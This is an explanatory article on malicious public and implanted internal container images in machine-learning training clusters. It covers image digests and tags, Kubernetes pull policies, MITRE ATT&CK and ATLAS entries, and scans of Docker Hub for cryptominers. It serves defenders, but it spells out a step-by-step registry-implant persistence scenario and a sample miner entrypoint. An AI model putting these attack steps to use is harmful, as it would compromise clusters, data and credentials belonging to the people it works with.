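# Malicious and Implanted Container Images in Machine-Learning Training Pipelines

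## Container images and how a training cluster runs them

A container image packages a filesystem with start-up settings, and a computer can start any number of identical containers from it. A container is a running program, or a small group of programs, that uses the files in the image instead of those on the host machine. Machine-learning teams rely on images because training software is awkward to install. Each version of PyTorch, a widely used framework for writing such software, needs matching versions of Python and CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on graphics processors (GPUs). A team can package a working combination once and run it on every machine it has.

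Most teams build on a large image that someone else has published, then run the result on machines that hold their data and models. An attacker can exploit this in two ways. They can publish a malicious image, which contains code meant to harm whoever runs it, and wait for somebody to download it. They can also get into an organisation's own store of images and replace one, so that every later job that uses it runs the attacker's code. The replacement is called an implanted image, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker techniques, lists this technique as T1525.

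### An example training image

Consider a team that wants to train a model on its own cluster. It writes a Dockerfile, a text file with the instructions for building an image:

```dockerfile
FROM nvcr.io/nvidia/cuda:13.5.0-cudnn-devel-ubuntu24.04
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y --no-install-recommends python3-venv
RUN python3 -m venv /opt/venv && /opt/venv/bin/pip install torch
COPY train/ /opt/train/
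CMD ["/opt/venv/bin/python", "/opt/train/train.py"]
```

The FROM line names the base image, on which the new image builds. Here it is one of NVIDIA's CUDA images, with the operating system Ubuntu 24.04 and cuDNN, a library of neural-network routines. NVIDIA publishes a "base" flavour with the CUDA runtime, a "runtime" flavour that adds mathematical libraries, and a "devel" flavour that also adds compilers' header files and development tools. This kind of base image is common. *Studying the Practices of Deploying Machine Learning Projects on Docker* (2022) found that most base images in machine-learning projects using Docker were operating systems, platform runtimes such as CUDA, language runtimes such as Python, or machine-learning platforms. The image therefore contains the work of at least two outside publishers before the team adds any code of its own, and the third line of the Dockerfile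 adds PyTorch and its dependencies.

The build tool runs the Dockerfile's instructions in order and stores the filesystem changes from each one as a layer. If it already has a layer made from the same parent, instruction and copied files, it reuses that layer; otherwise it redoes that step and every step after it (Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026, *ML in a Box*). When a researcher edits the training script, only the COPY layer changes, and the much larger PyTorch layer underneath stays as it was. This saves considerable work because machine-learning images are usually large. Jebari and colleagues tried to build 1,993 machine-learning Dockerfiles and measured an average image size of 10.27 GB.

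Images that build on the same base also share its layers, so hostile code in a base image ends up in every image built on top of it. Nor does a later instruction clean up an earlier layer. Docker's *Building best practices* gives the example of a variable that one instruction sets and a later one unsets: the value stays readable in the older layer. (Passwords leak from published images in the same way.)

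The team then builds the image, gives it a name, and uploads it to a registry, a server that stores images and delivers them on request:

```console
docker build -t registry.lab.example/ml/trainer:v7 .
docker push registry.lab.example/ml/trainer:v7
```

Docker Hub and NVIDIA's NGC catalogue are public registries. The example's registry is internal, so only the team's people and machines can use it.

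*The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a small university cluster that works much like this. The team keeps PyTorch images in a private registry under names such as "pytorch-2x-cu124". For the projects it deploys there, uploading source code to GitHub starts a pipeline that checks the code, builds and pushes the image, and deploys it to the cluster within five minutes. Such a pipeline needs credentials to write to the registry, and an attacker who steals them can push images too.

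### Manifests, digests and tags

Along with the layers, the push command uploads a configuration file and a manifest. The manifest is a small file that lists the configuration and the layers by their hashes, with the lowest layer of the base first. For the example it would look roughly like this, with invented and shortened hashes and with the base's many layers reduced to two:

```text
config    sha256:1a…   start-up settings
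layer 0   sha256:2b…   Ubuntu 24.04
layer 1   sha256:3c…   CUDA and cuDNN
layer 2   sha256:4d…   Python tools
layer 3   sha256:5e…   PyTorch
layer 4   sha256:6f…   the team's training code
```

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation derives from a file's bytes. SHA-256, the hash function that the standard for image formats recommends, gives 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same result. The Open Container Initiative, or OCI, maintains that standard. The digest of an image is the SHA-256 hash of its manifest:

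```text
digest = "sha256:" + SHA-256(manifest)
manifest contains SHA-256(config), SHA-256(layer 0), …, SHA-256(layer 4)
```

Suppose that somebody alters one byte of the training code. The hash of layer 4 changes, so the text of the manifest changes, so the digest changes. One string of 64 characters therefore fixes the whole 10 GB. The machine that downloads the image can recompute every hash and refuse content that does not match. (Many images, the CUDA ones included, come in versions for several processor types. An extra file, the image index, then lists one manifest per type by its digest, and the same reasoning holds one level further up.)

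The same bytes always give the same hash, so identical layers have the same digest. The layer list in NVIDIA's *CUDA Deep Learning*, the catalogue entry for a related base image, has four entries with the same digest. One is for an instruction that sets an environment variable, and the other three are for instructions that declare build arguments. None of these instructions changes any files, so all four produce the same empty layer.

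The OCI specification states that the guarantee holds only if the digest itself arrives by a secure route. An attacker who can edit the place where the team recorded the digest can substitute another. A matching digest shows that the downloaded image is the one recorded, but not who built it or whether its code is harmless. Signatures show who vouched for the image.

A tag is a much looser thing. It is a readable label, "v7" in the example, and the registry keeps a record of which image each tag currently points to. Anyone with permission to push can move it. The team can refer to its image in either way (the digest here is a stand-in):

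```text
registry.lab.example/ml/trainer:v7
registry.lab.example/ml/trainer@sha256:5b0bcabd1ed22e9fb1310cf6c2dec7cdef19f0ad69efa1f392e94a4333501270
```

On the day of the push, both lines fetch the same image. If a colleague or an intruder later pushes a different image as "v7", the first line fetches the new image and the second still fetches the old one. A reference can include both a tag and a digest, but the cluster then uses only the digest to download the image.

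Tags are routinely moved, which makes a hostile move hard to notice. NVIDIA periodically updates its supported CUDA tags to fix known vulnerabilities, and it deletes old tags after a set time. Docker notes that the tag "3.21" of Alpine, a small Linux image, might point to version 3.21.1 today and 3.21.4 three months later. The team in the example could add a digest to its FROM line to get the same base image in every build. However, it would then stop receiving security fixes automatically and would have to look up a new digest for each update. Docker acknowledges both drawbacks but recommends using a digest to anyone who wants full control over what goes into a build.

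Pointing a base image's tag at a new image does not change images already built from the old one, because their manifests list the old layers by hash. A rebuild can bring in the new base, but even then the build machine may use a stored copy of the old base. Docker's `--pull` option forces a check for a newer base. The `--no-cache` option reruns the team's own build steps but does not fetch a fresh base.

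### How GPU nodes fetch and start the image

Many clusters run Kubernetes, an open-source system that distributes containers over a group of machines called nodes. A user submits a description of a Pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes schedules, and the description names an image. The kubelet, an agent on the chosen node, then has the image downloaded if necessary and starts the container. If the image name includes no registry address, Kubernetes uses Docker Hub unless an administrator has set another default. With Docker Hub as the default, a job that specified only "ml/trainer:v7" would fetch whatever image the holder of the name "ml" had published there under that name and tag.

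Whether the node contacts the registry at all depends on the pull policy. Kubernetes' *Images* defines three settings. Under "Always", the node looks up the tag in the registry at every container start and downloads any layers it lacks. "IfNotPresent" makes it contact the registry only when it has no local copy of the image, and "Never" restricts it to local copies. Most users leave the setting out, and Kubernetes then picks a default from the way they wrote the name:

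| Image name in the job | Default policy | What the node runs |
|---|---|---|
| trainer:latest, or trainer with no tag | Always | Whatever the tag points to at that moment |
| trainer:v7 | IfNotPresent | Its stored copy if it has one, otherwise whatever the tag points to |
| trainer@sha256:… | IfNotPresent | The same content in either case |

The middle row matters if an intruder pushes a malicious image to the internal registry as "trainer:v7". Nodes that ran the job last week keep using their clean copy, while a node that joined the cluster this morning downloads the malicious one. The Kubernetes documentation warns of this mixture of old and new code, though with ordinary updates in mind. After the team moves the tag back to the good image, a node that stored the malicious one keeps running it, since nothing prompts the node to check the registry again. With "latest", the attack and the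 repair would both take effect at the next start of each container. A digest in the job description would have kept the malicious image out, provided that the intruder could not also edit the description.

On the university cluster of Li and colleagues, a workspace took about five minutes to start when the node had to download the image and about 20 seconds when the node already had a stored copy. The "Always" setting keeps most of this time saving, because the node downloads only the layers it lacks.

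Slurm is a batch scheduler common in scientific computing. On a Slurm cluster, a user typically passes an image name to the job command srun, and NVIDIA's *Pyxis* plugin runs the task in a container. Stanford's *Enroot*, a guide for users of its Sherlock cluster, explains that the companion program Enroot converts the image into a single compressed file, which later jobs reuse from a cache.

### What a training container can reach

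Security discussions of containers often dwell on escape, where a program breaks out of its container and takes over the host. Malicious code in a training image may have no need to escape. It runs with the same access as the training script, and a training script needs access to most of what an attacker would want:

- GPUs. The job cannot run without them, and the typical start command in NVIDIA's *cuda dl base* passes all of a machine's GPUs to the container. An intruder can use them to mine cryptocurrency.
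- Datasets and checkpoints, the saved states of a partly trained model. The cluster usually mounts shared storage inside the container. On Sherlock, Stanford mounts every cluster filesystem automatically, including the user's home directory and the research group's shared storage.
- Cloud credentials. A job that reads data from cloud storage needs a key or a token, which it commonly gets from an environment variable, a mounted file or a service on the cloud machine. Any other program in the container can generally read it too.
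- The cluster network. Training across several machines requires constant traffic between containers, and Kubernetes by default lets every Pod connect to every other unless an administrator restricts it.

Enroot runs containers without administrator rights. This helps protect the host but does little to protect the data in this list, because the user who started the job already has permission to read it and often to overwrite it. Access to each item varies by cluster, and a careful administrator can restrict access to everything except the GPUs.

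### Malicious and vulnerable images

A vulnerable image contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit, such as an outdated library with a known flaw. Nearly every large image contains such mistakes. NVIDIA scans its CUDA images before release for entries in the CVE list, the public list of known vulnerabilities, but acknowledges that it releases some images with such entries, partly because it does not control the base images. An attacker still has to find a way to reach and exploit the flaw, and an update usually removes it. A malicious image, by contrast, does its damage as soon as somebody runs it. An image is malicious if it contains code meant to do harm, even if the publisher included that code unknowingly, for example by packaging a library with a backdoor.

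Confusing vulnerable images with malicious ones leads to large errors, even in the academic literature. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (Wong, Chekole and colleagues, 2021) cites a report on about 4 million Docker Hub images, of which about 51% had exploitable vulnerabilities and 6,432, or 0.16%, contained malicious software, mostly cryptocurrency miners. A few pages later, the survey cites the same report for the claim that almost half of the images contain malware, which is about 300 times the reported share. People can make a similar mistake with scanning tools. A scanner that compares package versions with the CVE list will find an outdated library, but it won't find a program that an attacker wrote last week, because the list has no entry for it.

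Anyone can open a Docker Hub account and upload an image, but the hard part is getting people to use it. Docker marks some images as official or as coming from a verified publisher to help users choose. To implant an image in an internal registry, an attacker needs a stolen credential or some other way in, but the victim's own jobs then fetch the image, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to use it. A malicious public image can also reach the internal registry without a break-in. If the CUDA image in the example's FROM line contained malicious layers, the team's pipeline would build them into "trainer:v7" and push them to the internal registry.

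Evidence about these attacks comes from threat models, registry scans, studies of how machine-learning projects build their images, incident reports, and researchers' demonstrations. Most of it concerns containers in general. The findings on technique largely apply to training clusters too, because a GPU node fetches and starts an image by the same steps as a web server. But the share of malicious images among millions of Docker Hub uploads gives little idea of how often a training team would come across one, because such a team draws on a handful of well-known base images.

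## What the MITRE catalogue says about implanted images

The MITRE catalogue divides attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. MITRE's *Implant Internal Image* (2019) is the entry for technique T1525, and its only tactic is persistence. An attacker who already has access to an environment puts malicious code in an image there to keep that access. The definition of persistence in a sister catalogue, MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS), covers access that survives restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions.

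T1525 applies to containers and to "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented cloud machines. These machines also start from images, such as Amazon Machine Images, which hold everything needed to boot. The rest of this section covers containers, but the nodes of a rented training cluster are exposed to both versions of the attack.

According to MITRE, the implant gives lasting access if the tool that sets up the infrastructure always uses the latest image. This can happen with any tag, not just the one named "latest", provided that the attacker can move the tag and the nodes check the registry to see where it points.

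MITRE also describes an attacker who controls a machine on Amazon's cloud and has permission to list the available images. It mentions Rhino Security Labs' tool for planting backdoors in images. To replace an image, the attacker would also need permission to push. MITRE's example of a backdoor is a web shell, a script on a web server that runs whatever commands the attacker sends. Training containers seldom serve web pages, so an implant in one would more likely open a connection to the attacker.

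MITRE recommends three mitigations:

- Audit. The organisation periodically checks that nobody has modified its images. In the example from the previous section, the team could compare the digest behind "trainer:v7" with the one its pipeline recorded at build time.
- Code signing. The cluster accepts only images that a trusted party has signed.
- Privileged account management. As few accounts as possible can create or change images. The team could let only the pipeline push, and give the GPU nodes credentials that can only download.

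An audit doesn't cover the time between checks, and restricting push rights doesn't help if the attacker steals the pipeline's credential. *T1525 Implant Internal Image Mappings*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre with corporate members, also links the technique to 16 controls in NIST 800-53, a US government list of security measures. Ten concern access, identity or configuration. Another is vulnerability scanning, which would miss a newly written backdoor.

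### Malicious public images and the change of name

MITRE treats malicious public images as a separate technique, T1204.003, under the execution tactic, which covers getting the attacker's code to run. In MITRE's *User Execution* (2021), the attacker uploads a backdoored image to a public repository, perhaps under a name that resembles a legitimate one, and a user downloads and starts it without knowing what it contains. MITRE files the upload itself under another technique, Upload Malware. It distinguishes T1525 from Upload Malware by where the image ends up, since an implanted image sits in a registry inside the victim's environment.

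For T1204.003, MITRE again recommends audits and code signing, and adds network filtering and user training. Training makes sense when a person picks an image from a public site, but it would do very little against an implanted image, because the researcher submits a job with the same trusted image name as the day before.

T1525 used to cover some of this too. It was once called "Implant Container Image", and its older text, still available in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1525 Implant Container Image Mappings*, included Docker images that people use inadvertently and mentioned reports of these in cryptomining botnets. MITRE created T1204.003 on 30 March 2021. A month later, in version 9 of the catalogue, MITRE (2021) added containers as a platform and gave T1525 its present name and narrower definition. T1525 also lost the sentence about botnets, which had been its only mention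 of real attacks. An older document that cites T1525 as something attackers are known to do may therefore be referring to public images.

### Persistence through a registry, step by step

Suppose that an intruder has stolen a credential that can push to the example team's registry. The attack could go as follows:

1. The intruder downloads "trainer:v7", adds a layer with a small program, and changes the start-up settings so that the program starts alongside the training script.
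2. The intruder pushes the result as "trainer:v7". The registry already holds the old layers, so the upload consists of the new layer, the new configuration and a new manifest. The tag now points to that manifest.
3. A researcher submits a job that names "trainer:v7". A node with no stored copy downloads the malicious image. Training proceeds as usual, while the program uses the job's access to GPUs, datasets and credentials.
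4. The team notices strange network traffic. It erases and reinstalls every node and changes all passwords and tokens, including the stolen one.
5. The next job names "trainer:v7" again. The reinstalled node has no stored images, so it asks the registry and downloads the malicious one. The program runs again, this time with the new credentials that the cluster gives to the job.

After step 2, the manifest would look roughly like this, with invented hashes as before:

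```text
config    sha256:7a…   start-up settings, changed by the intruder
layer 0   sha256:2b…   Ubuntu 24.04
layer 1   sha256:3c…   CUDA and cuDNN
layer 2   sha256:4d…   Python tools
layer 3   sha256:5e…   PyTorch
layer 4   sha256:6f…   the team's training code
layer 5   sha256:8c…   the intruder's program
```

The team took every step that normally removes an intruder from a machine, but never checked the registry, where the malicious code was. Erasing the nodes made matters slightly worse, because some of them had held a clean copy of "v7" and now fetch the malicious one. The intruder can no longer push images, unless the job's new credentials allow it, but doesn't need to because the malicious image is still in the registry.

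This access lasts only while the tag points to the implanted image and jobs keep using it. If the pipeline rebuilds the image from source and pushes it as "v7", the tag points to a clean image again. If the team gives every build a new number, its jobs soon move to a clean "v8". A job that was already running when the tag moved keeps its clean image until its container restarts, which may take weeks in a long training run.

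### Digests, stored copies and shared base images

The outcome depends on how the job names its image and on what the nodes have stored. The table follows the same attack through the team's response, assuming that it erases the nodes before it discovers the implant:

| Arrangement | After the intruder moves the tag | After the team erases the nodes | After the team moves the tag back |
|---|---|---|---|
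| Tag, pull policy "Always" | Malicious | Malicious | Clean |
| Tag, pull policy "IfNotPresent" | Malicious on nodes without a stored copy | Malicious on every node | Still malicious on nodes that stored it |
| Digest of the clean image | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Image rebuilt on an implanted base | Malicious from the next rebuild | Malicious | Malicious until the team rebuilds again |

A digest works well here, but it is safer to record the one the build itself produced than to look it up by tag. Some pipelines push an image by tag and then look up the tag's digest in the registry. If the intruder moves the tag in between, the pipeline records the digest of the malicious image, and every job runs that image. The same thing happens if somebody updates old job files with the current digest of "v7" after the intruder has moved the tag.

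Stored copies can protect a cluster by accident, as the second row shows. But a cluster that adds rented nodes when demand rises gets little of this protection, because each new node starts without stored copies. On a Slurm cluster with Enroot, a converted image file in a user's cache can also remain after the attack or the repair.

The most durable place for an implant is a shared base image. Suppose the lab maintains an internal PyTorch image, and several teams name it in their FROM lines. The intruder replaces that image and leaves "trainer" alone. The next time a team's rebuild fetches the base, the pipeline copies the malicious layer into the team's image, gives it a new tag and pushes it from the usual account. Pinning the job to the new image's digest no longer helps, because the image was already malicious when the digest was computed. A digest in the FROM line would have stopped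 the attack, but the team would then have to make the manual updates that Docker warns about.

Checking the source code wouldn't reveal anything either. Microsoft points out in its advice on tagging images that an update to a base image can trigger a rebuild from the same Git commit (a saved version of the source code), producing an image with different content. The malicious rebuild looks to the team like a routine security update.

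Cleaning up takes longer too. After the lab restores the base image, each team still has to rebuild its own image, with a forced check for the new base. The shared layers do make the search easier. Every affected image lists the malicious layer in its manifest under the same hash, so an administrator who knows that hash can search the whole registry for it. (This fails if a build merges its layers into one or if the intruder planted several variants.)

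### Detecting an implant

MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1525* (DET0334, 2025) proposes watching for cases where somebody builds an image and pushes it to the internal registry, and a new deployment then uses it. The build and push commands appear in the Docker daemon's log on the machine where they ran. The registry's log shows pushes of new versions, and a push from an unrecognised user or context is a warning sign. Each organisation sets the time allowed between creating and using an image, the accounts it expects to push images, and the naming pattern of its trusted registries.

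MITRE says that attackers typically use a new image soon after creating it. Research teams do the same, as Li and colleagues do with their five-minute pipeline. If ten researchers each upload code three times a day, such a pipeline creates 600 images in a month of 20 working days and uses each one soon afterwards, so a single implant would add only one more case. DET0334 also covers `docker commit`, which saves the current state of a container as a new image, but a researcher who has installed a few packages by hand may use it innocently. Unfamiliar accounts are an equally weak signal in a lab where students and visitors come and go and everyone can push images.

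The strategy can also miss a real attack. An intruder who builds the image on their own computer leaves no build event in the victim's logs, only a push. If they push with a credential stolen from the pipeline, the account is familiar, and the registry's name matches the trusted pattern because it is the team's own registry. Defenders then have only the context of the push to go on, such as an unusual network address.

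A lab can spot malicious pushes much more easily if it lets only the pipeline push images. Any push from another account is then suspicious, as is a push from the pipeline's account when no build was running. If the lab never reuses version tags, it can also raise an alarm when an existing tag moves. An intruder who alters the shared base image would trigger these alarms once, when pushing the base, but the infected rebuilds that follow would look normal.

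MITRE's *User Execution* (2025), or DET0248, covers malicious public images by linking events that follow the download. Its warning signs include an image from a registry outside an approved list, a digest that nobody has seen before, and a job that uses a movable tag, has no digest or has the pull policy "Always". The container then starts programs such as curl, bash or Python to contact outside addresses, within a suggested window of 15 minutes. A new, harmless training image could show most of these signs if its Python script begins by downloading a dataset. Malicious code could also fall outside the window by waiting 20 minutes before contacting an outside address.

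The use of an unapproved image is easier to detect than the implanting itself. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense makes this point about AWS Config, an Amazon service that can compare running machines with a list of approved machine images. The Center rates the service's value against T1525 as "Minimal" because it detects an implanted image only once a machine runs it, and only if the image is not on the list.

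### Reported cases

MITRE lists known uses of a technique as "procedure examples". In May 2026 it had none for T1525, more than six years after creating the entry. In August 2026 it listed one for T1204.003, the group TeamTNT, which relied on users to download and run its malicious Docker images. Both counts predate version 20 of the catalogue, which according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) came out on 13 October with new campaigns and AI-related techniques. The lack of examples for T1525 makes it hard to judge MITRE's remark that attackers use implanted images quickly.

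An empty list is weak evidence that nobody implants images. MITRE depends largely on what victims and security companies publish, and outsiders can scan Docker Hub but cannot normally see into a company's internal registry. While MITRE was preparing its container techniques, the security community told engineers that the vast majority of observed attacks on containers led to cryptomining. Jen Burns, who worked on the catalogue, said in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v9 is out and includes ATT&CK for Containers* (2021) that other uses, such as stealing sensitive data, were "publicly under reported". A miner can be detected by its load on the processors, whereas a program that quietly copies checkpoints may never be noticed. This could explain the lack of reports, but it does not show that hidden cases exist.

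According to Microsoft's *The evolution of a matrix* (2021), the Center for Threat-Informed Defense quickly found more than enough public material to justify a catalogue of container attacks in general. T1525 is older than that project, however, and MITRE's catalogue includes it because the attack has been shown to be possible.

### The container-registry technique in ATLAS

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry that fits the training example more closely than T1525 does. In this entry, *Container Registry* (AML.T0010.004), an attacker pushes a manipulated image to the victim's registry and overwrites an existing name or tag. Users and automated pipelines may then pull the image during development or deployment. MITRE adds that an image may contain an AI model, which the attacker could alter. A team that fine-tunes a model stored in its image could therefore start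 from sabotaged weights even if the container held no hostile program for a malware scanner to find.

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, and Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a new filter that sorts techniques by this grade. The definitions in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) are:

- "Feasible": the technique has worked in research.
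- "Demonstrated": it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- "Realized": an attacker has used it in a real incident.

PromptRiskDB's *Container Registry*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, lists the container-registry technique as "demonstrated". It links the technique to one case study and no mitigations, so a team looking for defences has to go back to the three mitigations for T1525.

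The case study comes from the security company Trend Micro, whose researchers found more than 8,000 exposed registries, about 70% of which allowed write access. PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack* describes how they searched for registries, downloaded images and found AI models inside. The remaining steps describe what an adversary could do, which is to alter a model, push it under the original tag and wait for a pipeline to deploy it. Trend Micro has called the case study "based on a real-world data poisoning attack", but the ATLAS data classes it as an exercise, which fits the steps much better. Even the grade "demonstrated" is generous if it rests on this case alone, because the researchers showed that they could access the registries but did not overwrite an image.

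## Scans of public and exposed registries

Anyone can download images from Docker Hub, so researchers can collect them in bulk and search them for malware. The share they report as malicious ranges from under 0.1% to about 4%, mainly because they chose different images and defined "malicious" differently. Most of the figures come from companies that sell security scanners and benefit when the problem looks large. Thousands of registries meant for internal use also accept connections from anyone on the internet, and researchers have examined those too.

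### The share of malicious images on Docker Hub

*Understanding the Security Risks of Docker Hub* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2020), the main academic scan, collected 2,227,244 images but checked only about 20,000 of them for malware. These were the latest image from each of the 10,000 most popular community repositories, another 10,000 sampled from the less popular ones, and the latest images from Docker's 147 official repositories. The paper reported 42 malicious images. Dividing 42 by the whole collection therefore gives a rate that is far too low, about 1 in 53,000.

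Scanning every file would have taken too long, so the researchers looked only at programs that run when a container starts. Their software found the first program each image starts, then traced any others it launches. They submitted these programs to VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 50 antivirus companies, and treated a program as suspect if at least five companies flagged it. They then ran each suspect program in an isolated container and recorded its system calls and network traffic.

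This search found 13 malicious programs in 17 images, a rate of about 0.085%. None of the official images contained one. The other 25 images came from a second search, which assumed that people who publish one malicious image probably publish more. The team checked 132 images from the same repositories or developers and found new malicious programs in 25 of them, or 19%. They also found 27 related images with a malicious file they already knew, which the total of 42 does not appear to include. The two rates differ because the team selected the images differently.

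The method misses images that download their malware after starting. It also handled only compiled programs and shell scripts. The training image in the first section starts Python with a training script, so the software would probably have examined the Python interpreter and missed malicious code in the script.

In the same year, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the security start-up Prevasio ran all four million images then on Docker Hub in an isolated environment, watched their behaviour and scanned their files. It rated over 6,000 as harmful or potentially harmful. The figure of 6,432 images, or 0.16%, in the survey by Wong and colleagues comes from this scan. Miners made up 44% of the flagged images, malicious packages for npm (the JavaScript package manager) 23%, hacking tools 20% and Windows malware 6%. Some of these hardly belong in the count, because a security tester may package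 hacking tools on purpose and Windows malware does not normally run in a Linux container.

*Analysis on Docker Hub Malicious Images* (Chierici, 2023) describes Sysdig's scan of over 250,000 recently updated Linux images, excluding those from official and verified publishers. Sysdig extracted web addresses, IP addresses and secrets such as passwords and keys from the image layers, then checked the addresses against lists of malicious ones. It classed 1,652 images (0.66%) as malicious. TechRadar's *Over a thousand Docker container images found hiding malicious content* reports that only 608 of these, or 0.24% of the sample, were cryptominers. The next largest group contained embedded secrets. Chierici acknowledges that publishers may leave these in by mistake, and an image with a forgotten password is vulnerable rather than malicious. CNCF TAG Security's *Researchers at Sysdig find over 1650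 malicious containers in public Docker Hub* also mentions proxy-avoidance tools, which get around network filters and need not harm the person who runs them.

The highest rate comes from Qualys in January 2026. Gadhave's *How Public Container Registries Have Become a Silent Risk Multiplier* reports that roughly 4% of more than 34,000 images had direct links to cryptomining, and that over 2,500 images were confirmed malicious, 70% of them miners. The 2,500 can't be divided by 34,000 to get a rate, because 70% of 2,500 is 1,750 miners, while 4% of 34,000 is only about 1,360 images. The number of images scanned to find the 2,500 is therefore unknown. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found 30 mining images with a simple scanner and confirmed them by matching their cryptocurrency wallets to earlier attacks, but the number of images it scanned is also unknown.

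| Scan | Images checked | Counted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first search | about 20,000 | 17 | 0.085% |
| Liu and colleagues, related images | 132 | 25 | 19% |
| Prevasio, from Infosecurity Magazine | 4 million | over 6,000 | 0.16% |
| Sysdig, from Chierici | over 250,000 | 1,652 | 0.66% |
| Sysdig, miners only | over 250,000 | 608 | 0.24% |
| Qualys, from Gadhave, miners only | over 34,000 | about 1,360 | 4% |
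| Qualys, confirmed malicious images | not stated | over 2,500 | unknown |
| Unit 42, miners only | not stated | 30 | unknown |

The rates differ less if one counts only miners. Prevasio's rate falls to about 0.07%, close to the upper limit of 0.085% for the first search by Liu and colleagues, and Sysdig's falls to 0.24%. Sysdig could expect a somewhat higher rate because it left out the publishers least likely to upload malware. Qualys's 4% is still more than 50 times Prevasio's figure. Gadhave doesn't explain how Qualys chose its images, but he treats random-looking names as a warning sign. If Qualys collected images partly because they looked suspicious, its rate is a poor guide to Docker Hub as a whole.

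Repository counts are an even worse denominator than image counts. SoS-VO's *Millions of Malicious 'Imageless' Containers Planted on Docker Hub Over 5 Years* reports that the security company JFrog found 4.79 million repositories that contained a documentation page but no image. At least 3.2 million of those pages sent visitors to fraudulent sites. The pages can harm someone who follows a link, but a cluster cannot pull and run these repositories.

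### What the malicious images contain

Most of the miners are very simple. Sysdig found images with a start-up setting like this one, which is shortened here:

```dockerfile
ENTRYPOINT ["/bin/minerd", "-a", "cryptonight", "-o", "stratum+tcp://…", "-u", "…"]
```

The entrypoint is the command a container runs when it starts. Here it starts the mining program minerd, with the algorithm after "-a", the address of a mining pool after "-o" and the attacker's account after "-u". A pool combines the work of many computers and divides the earnings among its members. The image needs no software flaw and no further action from the user. In the first search by Liu and colleagues, every malicious program was the first one its image started.

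Malicious images usually have harmless names. Liu and colleagues found one called "mitradomining/ffmpeg", named after a widely used video tool, which contained a program, "/opt/ffmpeg", that mined Bitcoin. Gadhave lists "kkbb46xuq6s/nginx" and "eiprtvchdcom/drupal", which borrow the names of a web server and a content management system. Sysdig found several such images with identical layers under different accounts, each of which had published only one image. One attacker had probably opened all the accounts, so removing one account would have left the other images in place.

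A typing mistake would rarely lead to one of these images, although security companies call this typosquatting. When Docker Hub is the default registry, a user who asks for "nginx" gets the official image. To get the miner, they must include the attacker's account name. Chierici suggests that people copy the full name from a blog or forum along with other code.

Over 85% of the mining images that Qualys identified mine Monero. Unit 42 says attackers favor Monero because it hides transactions, CPUs can mine it efficiently, and its large trading volume makes the coins easy to sell. A typical miner would therefore compete for a training node's CPUs and not use its much more expensive GPUs. However, Unit 42 also found images that offered different mining programs under different tags, so an attacker can choose one to suit the victim's hardware.

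Sysdig found images with embedded public SSH keys, which let anyone with the matching private key log in to the container if it runs an SSH server and is reachable over the network. Trend Micro found more dangerous contents in Docker Hub accounts linked to the group TeamTNT, including credential stealers, tools for escaping from a container or attacking Kubernetes, and rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence. Credential stealers are a particular risk in training containers, which often hold keys to cloud storage.

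An image without malware can still come with a malicious start command. Publishers often suggest a command on the image's Docker Hub page, and Liu and colleagues showed that its options alone can be enough for an attack. The `-v` option, for example, gives the container access to a folder on the host. They built an image that contained no malicious software but could copy the contents of such a folder to an online repository. Docker Hub accepted the image and the command. The team then removed the dangerous options from the page and ran the attack only on their own machines. A malware scanner would have found no known malware in the image. The `-v` option would also look normal in instructions for a training image, because people routinely use it to give a container its dataset.

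Few users seem to check these commands. Liu and colleagues surveyed 106 Docker Hub users, and 90% of the 68 with a background in security research said they followed the publisher's directions exactly. The sample started with the researchers' colleagues and classmates, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

### Miners with machine-learning names

In December 2025 the security company Flare reported ten cryptomining images on Docker Hub with names that sound like machine-learning software, including "ai-train", "tensor-train-vis" and "predict". Morag (2025), in *Cryptomining Supply-Chain Abuse on Docker Hub*, found them by searching the files inside Docker Hub images for "xmrig", the name of a popular Monero miner, and grouping the results. The attackers uploaded the images between August and November under accounts such as "sandcorp" and "reymen44", and gave them tags that looked like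 version numbers. The ten images had 31,462 pulls in total and no stars, Docker Hub's equivalent of likes.

When one of these containers starts, a script launches Tor, which hides the source and destination of network traffic, and then launches the miner. The miner has almost the same name as the image and sits in the system's ordinary program folder, with its settings in a matching folder under "/etc". Morag traced ten Monero wallets and estimated that they received 35 to 40 Monero over about four months, worth roughly $5,200 to $6,300. The payments arrived at very regular intervals.

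Morag thinks the names are meant to attract developers who are experimenting with machine learning. They could also serve as camouflage on a machine the attacker already controls. An administrator who checks why a server is busy and sees a program called "ai-train" may well assume that a colleague is training a model. Morag identifies no victims, so it is unclear whether any machine-learning team ran one of these images.

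The same search turned up a much larger group of 64 images. The attackers uploaded these images between 26 June and 15 September 2021. The images had been pulled 6,498,377 times, an average of more than 100,000 each, but had no stars. They are named to look like common software such as Python, MySQL, Nginx and the build tool Gradle, and the account names are random-looking strings of hexadecimal characters. Each image is about 314 MB. The image Morag describes has a folder named after Gradle, but the only file in it is a miner, which runs when the container starts. The images had been on Docker Hub for over four years, although searching for the word "xmrig" was enough to find them.

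### Why pull counts do not count victims

Several of these reports give pull counts in the millions, but these counts don't measure how many people fell for a malicious image, as a 2018 case shows. An account called docker123321 had published 17 malicious images. According to a contemporary report that Liu and colleagues cite, the images had 5 million downloads in a year and earned their creators about $90,000.

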